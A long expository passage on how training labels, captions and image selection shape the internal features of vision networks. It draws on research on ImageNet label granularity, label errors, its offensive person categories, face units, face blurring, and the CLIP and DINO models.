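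Coarser labels mostly weaken features for the distinctions they remove, but finer labels don't always improve a network. Hong and colleagues studied vision transformers, which are a newer design than convolutional networks and process an image as a set of patches. They trained each network on the full ImageNet with either the most specific labels or labels a fixed number of steps further up WordNet's hierarchy. They then trained it further on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and measured its accuracy.

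| Steps up WordNet | Classes in first training | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 1 | 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2 | 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 4 | 519 | 77.53% |
| 6 | 160 | 75.53% |
| 9 | 38 | 72.75% |

Training only on ImageNet-1k gave 77.91%, so a network trained on roughly ten times as many photographs, labelled with 519 classes, did no better than one trained without the extra data. The photographs were the same in every row, so the labels caused the drop of almost ten percentage points from the top row to the bottom. But the most specific labels include those of ImageNet-1k, so training on them already covers many of the distinctions in the test. The experiment supports a link between labels and useful features, but it does not show that finer labels are better for every purpose.

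The drop is larger than the one Huh and colleagues found, partly because ImageNet-1k requires naming a dog's breed, while locating objects in PASCAL only requires recognising that it is a dog. A network that had lost its breed features could still do well on PASCAL.

Hong and colleagues tested how fine labels can get before they stop helping, using iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things labelled down to species. They first trained models on finer labels, then on sorting the same photographs into 11 broad groups. Finer biological labels reduced error, but error rose again when there were too many classes, and it was very high when each photograph had its own label. At each number of classes, randomly assigned labels gave the worst results of the alternatives they compared.

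They also made labels by clustering the photographs according to the features of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Clustering separately within each of the 11 groups worked better than clustering the whole collection, which could mix birds with plants. The number of labels mattered less than whether they followed differences relevant to the final task. For recognising animals, labelling dogs by 118 breeds would presumably help more than sorting them into 118 groups by background colour.

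Network size and dataset size also matter. Pirovano and colleagues varied both, using small networks and two broad classes that each contained four finer ones. To get a broad answer from a network trained on the eight finer labels, they added up the probabilities within each broad class. Their images came from sets of handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothes, and from CIFAR-10. Their main comparison of dataset sizes used networks with 10 to 60 hidden neurons.

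On all four datasets, fine labels improved accuracy when there were few training images and lost their advantage as the number grew. For a fixed number of images, fine labels helped networks with many neurons and harmed those with few. With little data, networks trained on either set of labels fitted the training images almost perfectly, but those trained on fine labels did better on new images. With more data, the networks trained on fine labels began to make errors even on their training images, which suggests that separating all eight classes was too hard for them. The point at which fine labels stopped helping differed between datasets and depended on how the finer classes were grouped.

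These networks are tiny compared with the ones interpretability researchers study, so we can infer little about ImageNet from the crossover points. Still, the result weakens any simple rule that more labels produce better features. A network with limited capacity may use it to distinguish breeds and represent something else less well, as the experiments with unrelated halves of ImageNet also suggest.

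Yang and colleagues created labels with no visual meaning. To make Fine CIFAR-10, they randomly split each of the ten classes in half and gave each half its own label, for 20 labels in total. Nothing visible distinguishes a cat labelled "cat 1" from one labelled "cat 2", so a network can separate them only by memorising images. Early in training, the last-layer activations clustered by the ten real classes. By the end, the two halves of each class had partly separated but were still closer to each other than to other classes. Arbitrary labels can therefore change a network's activations without replacing the structure that comes from the images.

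### Random labels

Completely random labels give a useful baseline, since any visual structure in the learned features must come from the photographs or the network's design. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found plenty of such structure in the first layer, which they explain by how small image patches vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so patches vary much more in overall brightness than in fine checkerboard patterns.

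Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the patches. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are independent directions of variation, and the eigenvalue $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount of variation along each one. Let $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance matrix of the trained filters. Maennel and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs,

$$\Sigma_x v_i = \sigma_i^2 v_i \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Sigma_w v_i = \tau_i^2 v_i$$

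The filters vary along the same directions as the image patches. The random labels and random starting weights favour no direction, so any preferred direction must come from the images. Training can still change the values $\tau_i$, which measure how strongly the filters vary along each direction. In experiments, as $\sigma_i$ increased, $\tau_i$ first rose and then fell.

The filters of networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed the prediction closely with both real and random labels, even though real photographs are not normally distributed. Maennel and colleagues suggest that a patch of $3 \times 3$ pixels is nearly independent of the label, because it gives almost no information about whether the image shows a dog or a ship. This fits the observation that curve detectors and other early features look alike in networks trained on different datasets.

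With these features, networks trained on random labels usually learned a new task faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the researchers corrected for changes in the overall size of the weights. Maennel and colleagues reproduced much of the benefit without any labels by calculating filters for three layers directly from the statistics of the images. When they then trained the network on real CIFAR-10 labels, its test accuracy was 40% after 100 steps, against 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

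With some settings, however, training on random labels made the next task slower to learn. Many neurons in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new images once the task changed. Making the network wider reduced the problem. The features these neurons detected were of little use for other photographs, as one would expect if the neurons had helped to memorise particular images.

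Gu (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels and summed up the finding as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Both kinds of network are trained on the same images, so if those trained on true labels resemble one another more than those trained on random labels do, consistent labels must help produce the shared features.

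ImageNet's labels are mostly right, so random labels are an extreme case. Direct evidence on how a modest share of wrong labels changes hidden features is harder to find. Maennel and colleagues note that a large body of research develops ways to limit the impact of having some wrong labels. Their results suggest that the first layer would change little. Later layers have more opportunity to memorise the errors. Northcutt and colleagues' finding that larger networks reproduce more of ImageNet's label errors is consistent with this, though they measured predictions, not features.

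### Consistent mistakes

Many of ImageNet's labelling errors are systematic, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat". Kisel and colleagues' figures imply that about 19% of all tiger photographs are labelled "tiger cat" ($23.8/(23.8 + 99.2)$), assuming that the "tiger" and "tiger cat" classes are the same size and that no other class contains tigers.

For photographs that a network can't tell apart, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs. The best prediction for a tiger is then 81% "tiger" and 19% "tiger cat", so training would connect tiger features to the "tiger cat" score. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the 999 other classes, each of those classes would get a probability of only about 0.02%, and the errors would add almost nothing to any one class score.

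Consistent errors can also make new features useful for lowering the loss. The mislabelled tiger photographs came from a different search query and may differ from the others, for instance in their backgrounds. A network that found such a difference could lower its loss by up to 0.49 nats per tiger photograph. With random errors there is no such difference, so the network could lower its loss further only by memorising individual images. Beyer and colleagues' result on desktop computers shows that networks can learn cues to which of several plausible labels an image received.

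If OpenCLIP's predictions are right, a photograph of a tabby is labeled "tiger cat" about 43% of the time ($57.2/(57.2 + 76.4)$), which is close to the random split in Fine CIFAR-10. Unless the "tabby" and "tiger cat" photographs differ in some other way, separate features for the two classes would help a network little, and it would probably treat them much like a single class.

A consistent labeling mistake can merge two classes or divide one, depending on what the photographs show. An audit that reports only the percentage of wrong labels can't distinguish these cases. The calculations assume that the labels are the network's only training signal and that it fits their frequencies well. A controlled experiment with realistic mistakes could produce different results.

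### What the tests can detect

After labels were merged, CIFAR-10's original classes could still be recovered with 93% accuracy, ImageNet's finer classes were about 15% harder to retrieve, and new dog breeds were nearly impossible to distinguish from familiar ones. Some of this variation comes from how similar the merged classes were, and the rest probably comes from differences between the tests. A clustering method or a linear classifier can detect a very small difference in activations if it is consistent. Methods that score unfamiliarity depend mostly on a network's outputs or on overall distances, which small differences barely affect.

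The same problem applies to interpretability tools. In the earlier example, the average activations of two breeds are 1 apart, while those of two labelled classes are 100 apart. A linear classifier can separate the breeds easily, but a sparse autoencoder may not represent the difference. Each breed lies 0.5 from their shared average, so an entry for breed would reduce the squared reconstruction error by only about 0.25 per photograph, compared with 2,500 for an entry that separates the two labelled classes. The penalty on active entries could easily outweigh the 0.25 reduction.

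Network Dissection could also miss the difference between breeds, because a difference of 1 in a unit whose activations vary by 100 would hardly change which positions exceed the unit's threshold. An interpreter would then report a dog unit and no breed units, even though the network had enough information to tell the breeds apart. Labelling the breeds separately would push their averages much further apart, making all of these tools more likely to find them. Labels seem to affect how prominent a distinction is more reliably than they affect whether any trace of it survives.

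A concept can be prominent in a network without having its own unit. Most of these studies measured accuracy, retrieval or clustering, and none counted dog or breed units before and after merging the labels. In the scene network that Bau and colleagues studied, some concepts matched more than one unit, and the network could still recognise ski resorts well with only the 20 most important of a layer's 512 units switched on. Their methods would work on two networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one with 118 breed labels and one with a single dog label.

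Such a comparison could test the multi-view theory's prediction that merging the labels weakens breed detectors but not snout detectors. It would need a concept list that includes breeds. Broden doesn't include them, but ImageNet's labels could supply them.

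## People, faces and offensive categories

ImageNet-1k has 118 dog classes and only three classes of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet networks trained on it form units that respond to human faces. The full ImageNet had thousands of labels for people, including slurs and traits that a photograph can't show. People are therefore a useful test of how closely a model's features follow its labels.

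### The person categories of full ImageNet

In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) counted 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet, containing about 8.3% of its images. Like all ImageNet categories, these came from WordNet. When ImageNet's makers built the dataset in 2009, they dropped every category whose WordNet definition described it as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but this missed a number of racial and sexual slurs.

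Other categories describe people in ways that a photograph can't confirm. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) list "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac", as well as separate categories for assistant and associate professors. One photograph labelled "snob" shows a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat.

ImageNet required extra votes for difficult categories, but these were only a partial safeguard. With enough candidate pictures, some will pass any vote, and Yang, Qinami and colleagues suspect that workers tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. Search engines add to the problem by returning the most distinctive pictures for a word. For example, nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" returns pictures of people in traditional costume, and workers accept them.

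### ImageNet Roulette and its critics

Crawford, a media scholar, and Paglen, an artist, brought these labels to public attention in 2019 with a website called ImageNet Roulette. They trained a network only on the person categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector located any faces and the network gave each one a label, often an insulting one. Paglen describes the project as a provocation in *ImageNet Roulette*. The accompanying essay argues that sorting pictures of people into categories is always political, so deleting the offensive terms would not be enough.

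The website was better evidence about the list of categories than about what the network had learned. A classifier like this one has to pick a label from its list, however poor the match. If it called a visitor a kleptomaniac, that label had the highest score, but the margin may have been tiny. The label didn't show that the network had a feature for anything resembling kleptomania.

Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accuses Crawford and Paglen of factual errors and a double standard on consent. Lyons co-created JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen's essay uses as an example of a training set. According to Lyons, researchers made JAFFE to study how people perceive expressions, and it was only later used to train classifiers. The women had agreed to scientific use, but Crawford and Paglen exhibited their pictures in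 Milan and Paris, and a photograph showing one of the women ended up for sale at Getty Images. Lyons also objects that the essay treats all datasets alike, whether researchers photographed people in a laboratory with consent or collected images in bulk from the internet.

These objections don't affect the evidence about ImageNet's labels, some of which Lyons also calls bizarre and demeaning. A different mistake in the essay matters more for interpretability. Crawford and Paglen write that the subset used in the ImageNet competition did not include the "Person" category, but it included three classes of people. They are right that it left out the offensive categories. GoogLeNet, AlexNet and most of the other networks in published feature studies trained on this subset, ImageNet-1k, so the offensive labels had no part in their training. Networks first trained on the full ImageNet are an exception.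 For example, the vision transformers that Hong and colleagues trained on 21,843 classes presumably learned the person categories too.

### Filtering the categories

Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's makers, filtered its person categories in two steps. First, 12 graduate students from four countries flagged as unsafe every category that was offensive or might offend if applied to the wrong person. The latter kind includes neutral words such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", so there are many more unsafe categories than slurs. Crowd workers then rated how easy it was to form a mental image of each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4.

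| Result | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but scored below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, and scored 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |

Only about one category in 18 passed both steps. The rating is an imperfect guide to what a photograph can show, because it measures how easily people imagine something. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she has a sibling. Unfamiliar words scored low, whatever they described. "Cotter", a word for a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

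The ImageNet team announced in September 2019 that it would remove the unsafe categories. In a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted that technical fixes would solve the deeper problems.

### What a network learns from an invisible trait

Even categories that people find hard to picture can have a look that a network learns to recognise. Yang, Qinami and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on 143 of the safe categories, each with at least 1,000 images, using 700 images per category for training and 200 others for testing. Its accuracy was 63.8% on the categories that scored at least 4 for how easily people could picture them and 53.0% on the rest, compared with 0.7% for guessing.

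Some of these looks had little to do with the category's meaning. "Ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times, was rated only 2.5 for how easy it is to imagine, but the network identified 89% of its test images correctly. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, some with no people in them, and workers had accepted them. The network recognised only 20.5% of the images for "conversational partner", which show all sorts of groups talking. It recognised only 40% for "bridegroom", although everyone found bridegrooms easy to imagine. WordNet has two synsets for the word, one for a man at his own wedding and one for a man who has recently married, and the network confused them.

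A model can therefore learn a feature from a label for an invisible trait, but the feature will follow whatever the pictures have in common. If an interpreter named a unit "Ancient" because it responded strongly to the images in that category, the name would suggest a detector for a kind of person, when the unit might respond to old stone and pottery.

### Face units without a face class

Networks trained on ImageNet-1k have the opposite mismatch, with features for people that have no corresponding label. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a program that shows how every channel of a network responds to a live webcam. They used a network nearly identical to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet-1k. Channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer responded to faces, and kept responding as people moved closer, turned their heads or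 changed the lighting.

This channel responded to the faces of a cat and of lions as well as to human faces. The nine training-image patches that activated it most were all human faces, which would normally be enough to name it a human-face detector. The researchers also found detectors for text, which, like faces, has no class of its own. They explain that both kinds of detector are useful because a face or a piece of text gives later layers partial information for choosing a class. Scene networks develop object detectors for much the same reason.

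GoogLeNet also has a general person detector, which *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists as unit 483. Yet *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* points out that people rarely appear in DeepDream pictures. The subjects of these pictures are therefore a poor guide to what the network can detect.

### Why faces help with other classes

ImageNet's photographs contain far more people than its class list suggests. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues ran a commercial face detector over all 1,431,093 images in the competition dataset and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the dataset. In 106 classes, more than half of the images contain a face.

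Faces are also very unevenly distributed among the classes:

| Group of classes | Number of classes | Images with a face |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 49 | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 44 | 35.3% |
| Insects | 27 | 1.8% |
| Birds | 59 | 1.7% |

Faces are about 28 times as common in pictures of musical instruments as in pictures of birds. If a network can't tell whether a blurry shape is a flute or a heron's leg, detecting a face nearby multiplies the odds that it's a flute by about 28.

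This advantage can be measured in nats, as in the earlier calculation for dog breeds. Let $p$ be the share of all images that contain a face, $p_g$ the share in group $g$, and $q_g$ that group's share of the dataset. A network that could detect only whether a face was present would lower its average loss by at least

$$H(p) - \sum_g q_g H(p_g), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

With the five groups in the table and a sixth for everything else, this gives 0.456 − 0.415, or about 0.04 nats. That is small compared with the 0.57 nats for telling dog breeds apart, but more than ten times the 0.003 nats for telling the three classes of people apart. The classes within each group also differ, which would raise the figure. But a network can get some of the same information from hands or shirts, so a face detector would add less if the network already detected those.

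### Face units without any labels

A network can also form a face unit when there are no labels at all. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network on them, using 1,000 computers for three days. Each stage of the network learned to minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \lVert W_2 W_1^\top x^{(i)} - x^{(i)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^\top x^{(i)})^2} \right)$$

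The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity, as in a sparse autoencoder. Each $H_j$ is the sum of the squared responses of a small group of units, so the penalty favours solutions with few active groups. The term $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The formula does not use labels.

The researchers then tested each unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 came from a collection of faces and the rest from ImageNet. The best unit separated the two sets with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best of 100,000 simple filters reached 74%, so the deep network's advantage was moderate. Some of the unit's apparent mistakes may have been correct detections, since many ImageNet pictures contain faces. The unit may also have partly detected differences in style between the two collections.

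Le and colleagues repeated the training after removing every frame in which a face detector found a face. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter. In this network, the face unit formed without labels, but only when the training data included pictures of faces. The researchers still needed labels to find the unit, because they picked it by its score on labelled test images.

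### Blurring the faces

Yang, Yau and colleagues made two versions of ImageNet to protect the privacy of the people in it, one with every annotated face blurred and one with a grey box over each face. They trained and tested 15 network designs on each version. On average, top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among a network's five best guesses) fell by 0.4 percentage points with blurred faces and 0.7 points with grey boxes.

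Blurring hides whose face it is, but the hair, neck and shoulders still show that someone is there, and even a grey box marks the position of a face. The networks may therefore have kept most of the benefit of detecting a person, so the small drop doesn't show that faces are unimportant to them. Accuracy fell much more for classes whose objects overlap with faces, by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks, because the blur often covered part of the object.

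Accuracy on some other classes changed for reasons unrelated to faces. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points on Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 on Siberian huskies, though most pictures in both classes contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them is close to arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred images happened to assign the husky label more often.

The researchers also trained the networks further to recognise attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Networks first trained on blurred ImageNet did about as well overall as those first trained on the original, though the results varied by architecture. AlexNet scored 50.7 with blurred ImageNet and 55.5 with the original, while VGG-13 scored 59.0 and 58.4. They suggest that networks may learn only general, low-level features from ImageNet and learn about faces during the later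 training.

### The MILAN audit

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) provides evidence that these networks already have face units before any further training. It introduces MILAN, a method that describes units in free text instead of choosing from a concept list. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, marks the regions responsible, and has a captioning model propose descriptions of what they share. The captioning model learned from people's descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision models. If $E$ is the set of marked images, MILAN selects the description $d$ with the highest value of

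$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high when a person would probably describe those images that way. The second, weighted by $\lambda = 0.2$, favours descriptions that people seldom use for other units. Suppose "people" has a probability of 0.10 for these images and 0.05 for units in general, while "human faces" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.005. The scores are −1.70 and −1.47, so MILAN chooses "human faces", the more specific description.

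The audit compared 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces with networks trained on the original. The researchers searched the unit descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes" and checked the matching units by hand, using only unblurred images. They found 213 units selective for human faces in the networks trained on the original images and 142 in those trained on the blurred version. Blurring the faces reduced the number of face units by a third, even though the class labels stayed the same.

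It is surprising that so many remained, because the networks had trained on very few clear human faces. The annotators had missed some, and more importantly, the animals' faces were not blurred. The channel that Yosinski and colleagues studied responded to people, cats and lions, and the face detector that Yang, Yau and colleagues used mistook many gorillas and dogs for people before workers corrected the errors. Features that networks learned from over a hundred breeds of dog may therefore also respond to people. The audit didn't test this, but a future one could by blurring the animals' faces too.

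Several of the face units in the blurred networks seemed to respond more strongly to particular groups of people. One responded mostly to women's faces and another mostly to Asian faces, although ImageNet-1k has no label for either group. The evidence is thin because it rests on the 15 images that activate each unit most strongly, and Gale and colleagues showed that such images can be misleading. For example, a unit that responds to long hair could look like a detector for women's faces. But such a unit could still affect groups of people differently, even if the network was never given labels for them.

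### Named people in CLIP

CLIP learned from captions instead of a class list, and captions often name people. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in CLIP that responds to Donald Trump. Such units respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. GoogLeNet's person detector, by contrast, responds to people in general.

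The Trump unit also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence, Trump's first vice-president. The researchers found no unit for the actor Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her. These units group people by association as well as by appearance, as one might expect from captions that mention them together. Naming a unit after one person can therefore hide that it also helps represent others.

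### What deleting a category removes

Deleting a category from a dataset prevents classifiers trained on the new version from outputting that label and removes the reward for separating that category from the others. If the curators delete the photographs too, a new network can't learn from them. For a category like "kleptomaniac", preventing the label is probably most of what matters, because the main harm was a network applying the word to someone's face.

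Deleting classes has much less effect on features that other classes also support. Without its three classes of people, ImageNet-1k would still have at least 103 classes in which most images contain a face, and detecting faces would still help a model tell instruments from birds. Removing the faces themselves has more effect, but how much depends on how thoroughly they are removed. Le and colleagues removed whole frames containing faces and lost their face unit, while blurring faces in the MILAN audit left two thirds of the face units. The two experiments used very different networks, so the comparison is only rough.

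Changing the dataset also does not change networks already trained on it. Crawford and Paglen point out that people had downloaded the original images and labels countless times before they disappeared from ImageNet's website. A model trained on captions has no list of categories to edit. Removing a word would require finding it in the captions, and the model could still learn much of what the word described from the pictures.

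## Models trained without class labels

Le and colleagues found a face unit in a network trained on unlabelled video frames, so at least some features form without labels. But that network was weak by later standards, and so were the early self-supervised networks that Bau and colleagues examined. The newer CLIP and DINO models allow a better test. CLIP learns from images with captions, and the DINO models learn from images alone. Neither is trained to predict a list of classes, and both rival good ImageNet classifiers, so the features found in them can't depend on training with ImageNet's labels.

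### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with each. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a scale factor that training also adjusts. The loss is

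$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when the model picks the right text for an image from the $N$ texts in the batch, and the second is small when it picks the right image for a text. Each is an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss, with the texts or images in the batch as the classes, so the classes change at every training step.

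CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so its training rewards a distinction only as far as people write about it. Each batch holds 32,768 image-caption pairs. If 1% of the images show dogs, each batch has about 328 of them. A model that matched dogs with captions about dogs, but could not tell one dog from another, would have a loss of ln 328, or about 5.8 nats, on each dog image. Any detail that the captions mention can reduce this loss, including the breed, a beach, a birthday hat or the name of a country.

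### How the DINO models learn from images alone

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe a training method that needs no text. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and gives them different crops of the same photograph. Each copy produces scores for a large set of "prototypes", about 128,000 in DINOv2, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_s$ and $p_t$. The loss is

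$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

so the student learns to predict the teacher's answer from a different part of the picture. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. The two copies could agree trivially by giving every image the same answer, and a further step prevents this by spreading the teacher's answers over the prototypes.

The prototypes resemble unnamed classes, and training determines what they respond to. The network is trained to give the same output for a crop of a beagle's head and a crop of its tail, which rewards features that identify the kind of animal. This training also rewards anything else the crops share, such as the light or the colour of the grass. The loss connects two photographs of beagles only if the network represents them similarly.

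DINOv2 adds a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches that only the teacher can see. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) kept both tasks in *DINOv3* and increased the model's size from 1.1 billion parameters to 6.7 billion. Long training made the features of individual patches less precise, so they added a penalty that keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the same model.

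### Features for Brazil and for accidents

The commonly studied versions of CLIP and DINOv2 are both vision transformers, so researchers can compare their features with the same tool. Stevens and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations from layer 11 of 12 for the ImageNet-1k photographs, then looked at the images that activated particular autoencoder features.

One entry in CLIP's dictionary responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the pavement at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The researchers found a DINOv2 entry that responded to the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP entry responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 entry did not respond reliably to all of these, and its strongest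 ImageNet examples did not show crashes. According to Stevens and colleagues, DINOv2 splits such scenes among entries for low-level patterns, such as crumpled metal.

A plausible reason for the difference is that captions can link images that look nothing alike. For example, the captions for a flag and a pavement may both contain the word "Brazil". DINOv2's loss has no comparable link between the two images.

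The evidence is thin, though. Stevens and colleagues show four CLIP features, for Brazil, Germany, the United States and accidents, and DINOv2 counterparts for two of them. They found the features by manual inspection and don't say how many of the 24,576 entries in each dictionary they inspected. They also chose the autoencoders' settings by looking at the resulting features. Each comparison started from a CLIP feature, so it could not have revealed any features that DINOv2 has and CLIP lacks. DINOv2 could also represent Brazil as a combination of several entries, which a search for one matching entry would miss.

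Even if the difference holds up in a larger sample, captions may not be its only cause, because CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different images. CLIP's training set may have contained more pictures of flags and car crashes.

### The same images with and without captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference. They trained a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same vision transformer design and 20 passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. They then froze both models and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of several datasets:

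| Test dataset | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Stanford Cars (makes, models and years) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made almost no difference on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a large difference for cars, and a smaller one for birds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine distinctions in general, but the result for flowers is slight evidence against this. Perhaps captions help most where people usually write the specific name. Car sellers usually give the make and model, but people posting pictures of flowers may not know the species.

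The team also looked for pairs of images that one model rated as very similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to match images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, while DINO tended to match images that shared colours or a style. The CLIP result fits its accident feature, which covers both photographs and cartoons. In a small follow-up test with images of different letters and digits, CLIP separated the symbols more, with an average similarity of 0.713 against 0.877 in DINO. DINO separated simple patterns such as grids and dots slightly more, but the difference (0.478 against 0.497 in CLIP) is too small to support much of a conclusion.

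When Liu and colleagues connected each model to a language model and asked questions about pictures, the clearest difference was again in reading. CLIP scored 47.5% on questions about text in images, and DINO scored 40.0%. The two were nearly equal on most other questions, although CLIP also led on general questions when paired with a different language model.

A much larger experiment suggests that even the advantage in reading depends partly on which images the model gets. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of model on the same two billion web images. With two billion parameters, CLIP scored 36.1 on questions about text and charts, and a model trained with DINOv2's method scored 26.8. The researchers then gave the second model no captions but changed its images:

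| Training | Share of the images kept | Text and chart score | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 100% | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 method | 100% | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| DINOv2 method, images containing text | 50.3% | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| DINOv2 method, charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 40.4 | 53.7 |

Every version of the DINOv2 model trained on two billion image presentations, so images in the smaller selections were repeated more often. Training on a well-chosen 1.3% of the images raised the reading score by more than captions did. Language still influenced this result indirectly, because the researchers selected the images with a model trained on both text and images. But they changed only the images, and that changed the features. The DINOv2 models trained on unfiltered images also matched CLIP's average score at five billion parameters or more.

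Neither experiment counted features, so neither can confirm that training with captions produces country features or that training on images alone does not. Comparing the SAE features of Liu and colleagues' two models would test this directly.

### Object and category features without labels

Features for particular categories can form without labels or captions. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selectivity*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied a network trained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels. Using a test from brain research, they showed the network separate sets of pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and words, and looked for units that responded more strongly to one set than to the others. They found such units for all four categories. Switching off each group of units impaired the recognition of different things, so the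 network used the groups for different purposes.

The loss did not contain the class labels, so they can't have caused these units and aren't needed for such units to form. However, the photographs came from searches for the class names, and many of them show faces. The researchers also decided in advance to look for those four categories, so the result doesn't show which other groupings the network had formed.

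DINOv2 has features for objects too. Stevens and colleagues found entries in its dictionary that responded to sand, beds, toilets, paintings and cars. When they suppressed the sand entry, a classifier that names each patch of an image changed its answer from "sand" to "earth" or "water", and its answers for the rest of the scene stayed the same. Suppressing the car entry also removed a van, so that feature did not quite match the English word "car".

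People may find features from models trained without class labels harder to recognise than those from a classifier. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants images that activated a feature and asked them to click where it would respond in a new image. On a scale where guessing gives 50, features from a vision transformer trained with class labels scored 86, compared with about 80 for both CLIP and DINOv3 and 71 for DINOv2. One explanation is that class labels push features towards things people have names for. But the test used ImageNet to train the SAEs and to choose the features that mattered most for predicting its classes, which may favour a model trained with class labels. Colin and colleagues also found that features confined to a small area were easier to interpret, which has no obvious connection to labels.

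### How ImageNet selected DINOv2's images

DINOv2 trained on 142 million images without labels, but ImageNet played a large part in selecting them. Oquab and colleagues started with about 1.2 billion web images and removed near-duplicates and images too similar to those in their test datasets. They then selected web images that resembled those in existing datasets, which they used as seeds. A network turned each image into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measured how similar the images were. For large seed datasets, the researchers took the web images nearest to each seed image, usually four. For small ones, they divided the web images into 100,000 clusters and took up to 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three seed images, with a limit of a million images per dataset.

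Each ImageNet-1k training photograph added 32 web images to the dataset instead of four. The dataset also directly included all the images in the full ImageNet.

| Source of DINOv2's images | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet, included directly | 14.2 million | 10.0% |
| Web images close to full-ImageNet photographs | 56.8 million | 40.0% |
| Web images close to ImageNet-1k photographs | 41.0 million | 28.8% |
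| All other sources | 30.1 million | 21.2% |

About 79% of the images are therefore in the dataset because they belong to ImageNet or resemble images in it. The other sources include landmarks, street scenes and smaller labelled datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, food and pets. Another source is ADE20K, the annotated scenes that Stevens and colleagues used to test the sand and bed features.

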